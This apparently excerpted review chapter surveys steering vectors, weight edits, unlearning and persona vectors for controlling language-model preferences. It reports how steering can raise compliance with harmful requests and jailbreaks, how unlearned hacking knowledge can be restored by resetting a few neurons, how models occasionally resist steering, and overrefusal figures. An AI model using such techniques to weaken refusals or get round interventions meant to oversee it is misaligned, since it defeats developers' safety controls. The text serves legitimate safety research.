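Full fine-tuning of a layer changes both W and b. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, changes only W, and builds ΔW by multiplying two much smaller tables. Constant steering changes only b. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter adjusts 64,000, and constant steering adjusts 4,000.

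The formula also shows a limit of constant steering, which adds the same Δb in every context. The effect of a change to the weights can vary with context because ΔW multiplies the input.

The paper then separates two effects of an intervention. One is movement towards the target concept, such as positive restaurant reviews. The other is loss of competence, as when the model writes gibberish or forgets that it was writing a review. (Xu and colleagues call competence "utility", but it has nothing to do with the utilities fitted to choices.) They measure both with matched pairs of answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite:

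leaning = log( P(positive answer) / P(negative answer) )

competence = P(positive answer) + P(negative answer)

Suppose a model gives the positive review a probability of 0.3 and the negative one 0.1. The ratio is 3, and competence, their sum, is 0.4. A well-chosen push might change the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.04, which triples the ratio to 9 and leaves competence at 0.4. If a harder push makes them 0.09 and 0.01, the ratio is also 9, but competence falls to 0.1 because most of the probability has gone to other text. This measure of competence is crude, since some of that other text could be good reviews.

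The researchers varied the strength of several interventions on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with target concepts that included psychopathy and power-seeking. Fine-tuning, adapters and steering vectors all had similar effects. The models' leaning toward the target concept grew linearly with strength at first, then levelled off. Their competence was highest close to zero strength and fell as the interventions got stronger in either direction.

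To explain this, Xu and colleagues suppose that a model's ordinary activations occupy a limited region, and that later layers can interpret only what lies in or near it. A push along the concept's direction changes the leaning, but it also carries the activation out of the region. They describe the second effect with a decay factor D, which is close to 1 inside the region and shrinks outside it:

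D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−k)

m₀ is the strength at which the activation sits in the region, and L and k control how quickly the factor decays. Leaning follows (a × m + c) × D(m) plus a constant, and competence follows a scaled D(m) plus another constant.

Some invented values show the cost. Let m₀ = 0, L = 4, k = ½, a = 1 and c = 0.

| Strength m | Gain in leaning, m × D(m) | Decay factor D(m) |
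|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 0.24 |

Doubling the steering strength from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 to the model's leaning but nearly halves the factor that competence depends on. Past a certain point, steering harder makes the model less capable and barely strengthens its preference.

Curves of this form matched the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is limited evidence for the explanation, because the formula has enough adjustable numbers to fit many smooth curves. The trade-off holds even if the explanation is wrong. It also applies to fine-tuning, so it is not a reason to prefer training over direct control.

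### A model built with named concepts

In most models, researchers must search for the direction they want to change. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B so that everything the model writes passes through a layer of concepts that people can name. An operator can look up which concepts were active during a harmful answer and turn them down. The operator can also record the pattern of concepts behind a refusal such as "I cannot help with that" and activate the same pattern when a harmful request arrives.

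Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a test of Steerling-8B on harmful prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation, sampled from the public WildGuard dataset. The two kinds of control together cut the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. The starting rate was so high because Steerling-8B is a base model with no training in refusal. The company adds that the combined controls beat fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuning was done on a different model, LLaMA-8B, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

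Attacks still succeeded 29% of the time, which is a lot for a safety measure. More than a third of the prompts that worked before still worked afterwards. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time. The result also suggests that naming a model's concepts does not guarantee control over everything those concepts help produce. Harmful answers may draw on concepts that look harmless, or on a combination that nobody thought to turn down. Guide Labs acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the concepts, and that it has only begun to stress-test the method's reliability.

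A system that imposes the pattern of a refusal also needs a way to decide which requests to refuse. If a separate filter decides, the system's safety depends on that filter. The published results also don't include how often the controlled model refuses harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind.

### Editing the weights

In November 2026, an AI's edit to another model's weights drew wide attention. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

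*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how the edit worked. Qwen tended to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93% of its answers to MATH-500 hit the length limit before reaching a solution. Astra wrote four short passages of useful reasoning and a looping version of each, ran them all through Qwen, and subtracted the average activation on the useful passages from the average on the looping ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gave a "loop direction", u.

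Each layer of Qwen ends one of its steps by adding up a few thousand fixed vectors, in amounts that depend on the context. Some of these vectors point partly along u, so they push the model towards looping whenever they are active. Astra changed each vector w that it selected as follows:

new w = old w − α × (u · w) × u

At α = 1, the vector no longer has any component along u. Astra edited 64 vectors in each of two layers with α = 6, which turns a push of 1 towards looping into a push of 5 away from it. Accuracy on a sample of training problems rose from about 9% to 55%. The direction mattered, since a control edit with a random direction reached only 12.5%.

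Two weeks later, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to a form of steering. At every token, the edited weights push the activation along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. In the formula from *Why Steering Works*, Astra's change to W can only add a multiple of u. The researchers improved on the edit by training a second vector to set the strength of the push. They also found that Astra's short invented passages gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers did.

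The procedure did not require an AI either. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right vectors and strengths with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. It matched Astra's result on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9% in his tests) while changing an eighth as many weights. When he also replaced Astra's direction with one from a simple repetition detector, accuracy was still 47.8%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the original report blurs the distinction between experiments in which Astra studied raw weights with no tools and the Qwen experiment, in which it wrote Python programs.

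The edit removed an obstacle to an ability that Qwen already had. Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but made no meaningful difference to its mathematics. Looping is also a much simpler target than a preference, because a short program can detect it and nobody disputes that it is a fault.

Another experiment by Takehi and colleagues comes closer to the source claim. Given only the rules of some simple games, Astra wrote the weights of small networks that played them. These networks were not trained, yet they outplayed networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. But whoever writes a game-playing network knows exactly what counts as success and can work out what each part should compute, and neither is true for honesty in a language model.

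Other weight edits are derived from training. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and another to show its opposite. They subtract the second set of weight changes from the first, then add the result to the model's weights or subtract it from them. They report that this often generalises further than activation steering. The method reduces how much good training data a developer needs, but it still requires fine-tuning two copies of the model.

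### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers sometimes want to delete something from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help an attacker break into computers. Unlearning methods retrain a model until it fails questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

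Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, because an active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activation in proportion to how active it is. (The vectors that Astra edited in Qwen were of this kind.) Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, with no extra training or labelled examples.

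新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the unlearning tests used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When asked to pick A, B, C or D, as is usual, some of the retrained models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers then removed the letters and compared how probable the model found the text of each answer. Of 23 retrained models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

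Unlearning hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a trigger that disrupted the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test produced models of this kind. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers before the last layers suppressed it. In these models, unlearning had made neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with one method.

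Undoing the change was sometimes easy. In several cases, the researchers brought some correct answers back to first place by restoring a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a single direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

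Earlier tests of models' behavior had suggested the same. 新智元 cites a 2024 study in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models recovered up to 88% of their original accuracy on other facts they could not have deduced from those.

Hiding knowledge without removing it can still be an improvement, since an ordinary user may never reach it. It is much less reassuring in an open-weight model, because anyone can change the neurons back. The findings support the evidence claim, because examining the model's internals exposed a failure that the standard test had missed. Direct edits to preferences could fail in the same way. An edit that stops a model from expressing a bad preference may have blocked the output and left the preference in place, and the model's behaviour in tests would look the same as if the preference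 had been removed.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

A simple alternative to steering a model is to tell it what to do in a prompt. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compared the two and found that prompting worked better. The model has to work a given concept into its answers while still doing what the user wants. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them lowers it more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

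Plain prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning beat most of them. Sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler techniques, although many researchers had hoped they would provide precise controls.

Researchers at the time made most steering vectors by subtracting one average activation from another. Later researchers trained the vectors instead. One such method, RePS, adjusts the vector so that adding it makes answers containing the concept more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that RePS narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but did not close it. When the aim was to suppress a concept, RePS also withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction.

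Xu and colleagues compared trained vectors with fine-tuning on ten AxBench concepts. They also introduced a training objective, SPLIT, which rewards a stronger leaning and penalises loss of competence. The table shows the overall score, out of 2.

| Intervention | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Vector, difference of averages | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Vector, trained on sample answers | 1.45 | 1.58 |
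| Vector, RePS | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Vector, SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Low-rank adapter, best of three objectives | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Fine-tuned layer, best of three objectives | 1.64 | 1.43 |

Training the vectors made a large difference, and the best ones matched the adapters with far fewer parameters. On the psychopathy questions, the untrained vector barely moved Gemma from chance (53% against 50%), while trained ones reached 97% to 99%. The smaller differences in the table are not reliable, because each concept had only eight test questions. The comparison also omits prompting, so it cannot show whether trained vectors overturn AxBench's main result.

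Herbster and colleagues report that a 2025 Anthropic study reduced dishonesty on the MASK benchmark by only 15% with steering and got better results from fine-tuning. Their own best steering method reduced it by 60%, which they attribute to better examples for finding the direction and a careful choice of layer. But Llama scored 93 for honesty without steering when prompted to tell the truth, and at most 77 with steering when prompted to lie. A developer who controls the prompt can probably improve honesty more by instructing the model to tell the truth than by steering it. Steering is more useful when someone else writes the prompt, or when fine-tuning has already damaged the model.

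The steering vectors that perform competitively with fine-tuning are also trained, like Zhang and colleagues' controllers, so errors in the training examples can end up in the vectors just as they can in the weights.

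## Why an intervention changes more than it was meant to

The best steering vectors can change a behaviour about as much as fine-tuning does, but direct control also requires that the model's other behaviours stay the same. A developer who makes a model more honest does not want it to become ruder, or easier to talk into helping a criminal.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A model represents more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so many concepts share the same numbers. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so pushing an activation along one also moves it along others.

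*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures how steering a model to change one behaviour affects others. The benchmark, first released in September 2025 as SteeringControl, has 17 datasets in seven areas: harmful requests, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, factual honesty, and moral and political judgement. The researchers applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each steering vector aimed to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or make the model answer harmful requests. They then tested the steered model on all the other areas.

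They summarise the side effects in a single number, called entanglement:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change in score across all datasets outside the target area. Squaring makes rises and falls count equally and gives large changes more weight. If steering moves one of four scores by 20 points and leaves the other three unchanged, the average change is 5 points, but entanglement is √(400/4) = 10.

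Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed the most, by more than 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. A developer who tested only the model's reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes.

The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-wing and Llama's more right-wing. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias. Steering models to answer harmful requests made them more flattering, but did not always make them more toxic. Steering sometimes even worsened the behavior it was meant to improve. In Gemma, four of the five methods did worse against hallucination than no steering.

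Training has side effects too. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety, and emergent misalignment is a more extreme case. Their own results undermine the idea that acting on a chosen representation is inherently precise, but don't show that training has smaller side effects than steering, because they did not compare the two.

### Overlap with refusal

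In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) traced one side effect of steering to a likely cause. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards and away from traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. They counted how often each model complied with harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreak prompts.

The researchers chose traits with no explicit link to refusal, yet compliance changed in every model. The change was usually less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak prompt, but ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise with one.

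A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards flattery generally raised compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs lowered it. A better guide was the angle between the steering vector v and the model's refusal direction r, which the researchers measured by cosine similarity:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (length of v × length of r)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal direction r is (0, 1) and the vector for self-awareness is (3, −4). Their similarity is −4/5 = −0.8. Adding the self-awareness vector makes the model act more self-aware, but it also moves the activation 4 units away from refusal.

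In five of the six models, cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how different vectors affected compliance, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. These figures come from the type of jailbreak prompt that showed the pattern most clearly. Within the Qwen family, the same amount of overlap had a larger effect in larger models, so the problem may be worse in models larger than these.

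Subtracting the part of v that lies along r before steering removes only some of the side effect. In the example, the subtraction leaves (3, 0), which no longer points away from refusal. In practice, it reduced the average change in compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap is not the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

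Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by using training to find the direction to remove. They wanted the steered model to refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one, the vector to keep its intended effect, and refusals of harmless requests not to increase. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three traits and seven test conditions.

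| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

In each model, the corrected vectors kept on average between 88% and 113% of their intended effect. The correction also worked against three types of jailbreak that the researchers had left out of the training. The main drawback was in Llama, where the refusal rate on borderline but harmless requests was up to about 4 percentage points higher than with the original vectors.

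One of the three traits was corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, which many safety researchers want in AI systems. Steering Llama towards it with the original vector raised compliance with harmful requests by 18 points. The corrected vector made the model just as corrigible but raised compliance by less than 2 points.

This is the best evidence so far that engineers can separate a vector's intended effect from a harmful side effect. However, the models are fairly small, and the researchers chose the three traits that responded best to steering. The method also protects only the behaviour that engineers specify, so a vector corrected for refusal might still change the political views a model expresses. The refusals it restores were also learned in post-training.

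### One direction with several effects

People who steer models usually assume that a direction has a single meaning and that a larger push along it gives more of the same effect. These assumptions are part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis also implies that adding two directions combines their concepts, so that "informal" plus "feedback" gives informal feedback.

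*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), published in November, gives counterexamples to both ideas. In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours, including writing with a negative tone. At each of four strengths, the vector produces one of these behaviours and not the other three.

In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steers the model toward a different task. Adding both at once makes the model do a third, unrelated task.

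A simple calculation shows how a network could do this. Suppose a later layer computes the following from x, the strength of the push along some direction:

response = max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

A set of units can give a response of 1 when a vector is added at strength 2, but 0 at strengths 1, 3 and 4. A second set could respond only at strength 4 and trigger a different effect. Two vectors added together can also have an effect that neither has alone. If x and y are their strengths, max(0, x + y − 1) is 0 when either is added alone at strength 1, and 1 when both are. Networks contain many steps of roughly this kind, although Hewitt's vectors may work differently.

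A vector used to directly control a model's preferences may have different effects at strengths other than the one tested. Two vectors that are safe alone may also be unsafe together, which matters to a developer who wants to set several preferences at once.

A natural objection is that the vectors are artificial. An optimiser searched a space with thousands of dimensions for points with strange effects, and the model might never produce such activations by itself. Vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another might have fewer unintended effects.

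Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors made by averaging activations more natural than vectors found by optimisation. Such an average is also an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and the optimised vectors steer better with less damage to the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

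The experiments show that a direction can have several meanings, but not how often ordinary steering vectors do. Xu and colleagues found that a model's leaning towards a concept grew steadily with steering strength at first, so a linear approximation is often fair over a limited range. Developers can take little reassurance from this, though, because the steering vectors that rival fine-tuning are also produced by optimisation. Hewitt advises evaluating each intervention thoroughly instead of relying on assumptions about what a direction means.

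### What a model says and what it does

An easy way to check an intervention is to ask the model about itself. If a vector is supposed to make a model cautious, the developer could give the model a questionnaire about risk. This works only if the vector changes the model's answers and its behavior in the same way.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further can earn more but risks a loss. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take specific risks.

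They made steering vectors with nine methods, which fall into four groups according to the source of the vector:

- **Task instructions:** text telling the model to take or avoid risks in one of the games.
- **Own choices:** the model's activations when it played more or less boldly, with no description of risk.
- **Risk descriptions:** accounts of a risk-taking or cautious person, with no mention of the games.
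- **Personality profiles:** broad traits such as being outgoing, with no mention of risk.

The researchers applied each vector in both directions and measured the difference as a multiple of the typical spread among random vectors. They counted an effect as real if this multiple exceeded 3.5. The table gives the median for each group.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
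|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but never changed how they played. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed their play in all 16 tests, but had little effect on what they said about themselves. This difference remained when the steering was stronger.

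Task instructions seemed to affect both, but mostly through a shortcut. An instruction to turn over as many cards as possible also pushes the model towards large numbers. When the researchers removed 12 directions for such cues, the vectors made from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while those made from the models' own choices kept 74%.

Even the vectors that worked best on behaviour did not capture a general taste for risk. A vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The vectors had changed how the model played one particular game, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to set a broad preference.

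Kocielnik and colleagues could also control behaviour and self-report at the same time. When they added a vector for one to a vector for the other, both moved in the same direction in 91% of cases, so adding vectors often works as the linear picture predicts. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model would then describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

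A steered model's self-reports are therefore weak evidence about its preferences. Developers can avoid this problem by building vectors from choices, as Gilg and colleagues did, and testing them on choices in several settings. Whether larger models show the same split is unknown, and card games are very different from the decisions of an agent with real responsibilities.

### Models that notice or resist steering

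Interventions may also fail because the model counteracts them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while boosting an unrelated feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for positions of the human body. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the feature was still being boosted.

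Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in only 7.4% of steered trials, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of all trials. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate to 14.8%. The measure would miss any recovery that the model didn't mention in its answer.

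The model can do this without detecting the vector, because it can read the off-topic text it has just written. An unsteered Llama given the off-topic opening of a steered answer restarted more often than the steered model did. But reading its own text does not seem to explain everything that follows. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic passage to continue, a judge scored the continuation at 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage. Text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. The wording of a correction may help more than other text does, or the model may have some internal mechanism that counteracts the steering.

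McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could interfere with steering for safety, since a model cannot distinguish helpful interventions from hostile ones. They did not test this. A vector for honesty would not push an answer off topic, so the model might have much less to correct.

Other researchers test whether a model notices an intervention by adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" to its activations and asking, "Do you detect an injected thought?" In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.8% of the trials that had one and in none of those that did not. When the researchers removed its refusal direction, it reported one in 63.8% of the trials with an injection and 7.3% of those without. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of their ability to detect injections.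 Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

The prompt can matter as much as the training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported 0.3% of injections by default. When its prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

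These results may not show that models can sense their own states, because steering could simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B also pushed it towards answering yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. A low false-alarm rate does not rule this out, because false alarms are measured in trials without steering.

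The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes another test, which injected one concept into open models and asked them about a different one, such as injecting "oceans" and asking about masquerades. The models said yes about as often as when the question named the right concept. This could mean that their reports are a side effect of steering. The result also fits *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a study of two large open models, which concluded that the models can detect an injection but are poor at identifying the injected concept.

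The evidence for real detection is stronger in larger models. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered along the difference between them, first one way and then the other. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times. If steering only pushed the model along a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector should have pushed it towards "no".

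Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's ability to detect injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report them. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of injections. Afterwards, the best one detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on prompts without an injection. However, a trained Gemma-2-9B detected only 1% to 9% of injections when the vectors were made by methods that gave very different directions from those used in training.

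Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering had made the original models write gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safety. One model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any steering.

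Current models therefore rarely overcome an intervention, even when they detect it. The more immediate concern is that when a developer uses steering to test how a model would behave in some situation, a model that detects the steering may behave differently because of it.

### How well narrower interventions work

Developers can limit side effects by intervening less often. Conditional steering adds a vector to a model's activations only when they meet some condition, such as resembling those for harmful requests. Siu and colleagues found that, for changing how models responded to harmful requests, conditional steering was as effective as steering without safeguards and had much smaller side effects. It also did well against hallucination. It did poorly against bias, probably because the bias questions looked like the ordinary requests that the researchers had used to set the condition,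 so the steering came on too often.

Even conditional steering could have serious side effects. Using it to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B made the model more willing to answer harmful requests and much more biased.

Another precaution is to discard any vector that changes the model's responses to ordinary requests too much. Siu and colleagues did this by default. Without this step, side effects were much larger in most cases, often more than double, although the steering was sometimes more effective.

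In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* advised researchers to measure the side effects of steering before using it, and to report how it affected the model's scores on standard benchmarks and its predictions of good text. Later work shows that these checks are too broad.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) separate three questions about whether an intervention is specific: whether the model keeps its general abilities, whether it keeps the behaviours most closely related to the target, and whether it keeps those behaviours when someone is trying to break them. Of the 12 earlier steering papers they reviewed, most tested general abilities, two tested related behaviours, and none tested those behaviours under attack.

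The researchers' own test case is overrefusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried to reduce overrefusal in four models with five steering methods, all set up to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

One of the methods finds a direction for mistaken refusals, removes the part that overlaps with justified refusals, and erases what remains from the model's activations. The table shows its results before and after steering, in percent. Safety is the share of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge did not rate as harmful.

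| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The last column of results shows that the intervention made all four models easier to jailbreak. A developer who looked only at the first three columns would probably approve it. Each of the other four methods also made the models easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen's activations. Jailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests, and Qwen's activations for these prompts were close to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that seem harmless will therefore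 also affect the disguised ones.

Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors passed the kind of test that these failed, possibly because Li and Kasneci included jailbreak prompts in training. Their task was probably easier too, since they steered traits such as self-awareness, while overrefusal steering has to weaken some refusals and leave others intact. Goyal and Daumé doubt that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks will protect against new ones. Li and Kasneci's success with three unfamiliar types of jailbreak is encouraging, but it covers only three models and one side effect.

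Narrower interventions have reduced the side effects that researchers knew to look for. To find the others, developers have to test the steered model broadly and under adversarial attack, with the combination and strength of interventions they plan to use.

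## Using interpretability to shape what training teaches

Steering and weight edits change preferences that a model has already learned. Developers can also intervene during training, using what they know about the model's internals to control what it learns from the data. The model's preferences still come from training in this approach, and the finished model usually runs without a steering vector.

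### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model uses the description to write one set of prompts that encourage the trait and another that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the target model's average activations under the two sets of prompts.

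Chen and colleagues also use the vectors to screen training data. They measure how far each training answer extends along the vector, then subtract the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt. For example, if the training answer scored 3.0 and the model's own answer scored 1.2, the example would pull the model towards the trait by 1.8. Developers can drop the examples with the largest differences before training.

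Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights learn less of the trait. Suppose the training answers show sycophancy at a level of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the vector supplies 3, the weights only have to supply 1, and the model drops to 2 when developers remove the vector after training.

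In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with steering at strengths of up to 3. The table shows the trait score at the highest strength, and the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded without and with steering.

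| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

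"Preventative" overstates these results. Only Llama's sycophancy fell by more than half, although the data were deliberately extreme. The models lost little ability. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths tested, and answers stayed coherent.

The last column shows a side effect that the trait scores and MMLU would miss. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, and most of that shift came at strengths where the trait score was still above 96%. Here the side effect was welcome, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged the models' refusals, and steering may have mainly counteracted the damage. For sycophancy, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench result did not change, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.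 Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

A persona vector may also go out of date as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors keep changing throughout pretraining, though mostly near the start.

### The personas behind emergent misalignment

Persona vectors start from a trait that someone has thought to name. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) starts instead from observed behavior. It examines what changes inside GPT-4o when fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice makes the model broadly malicious.

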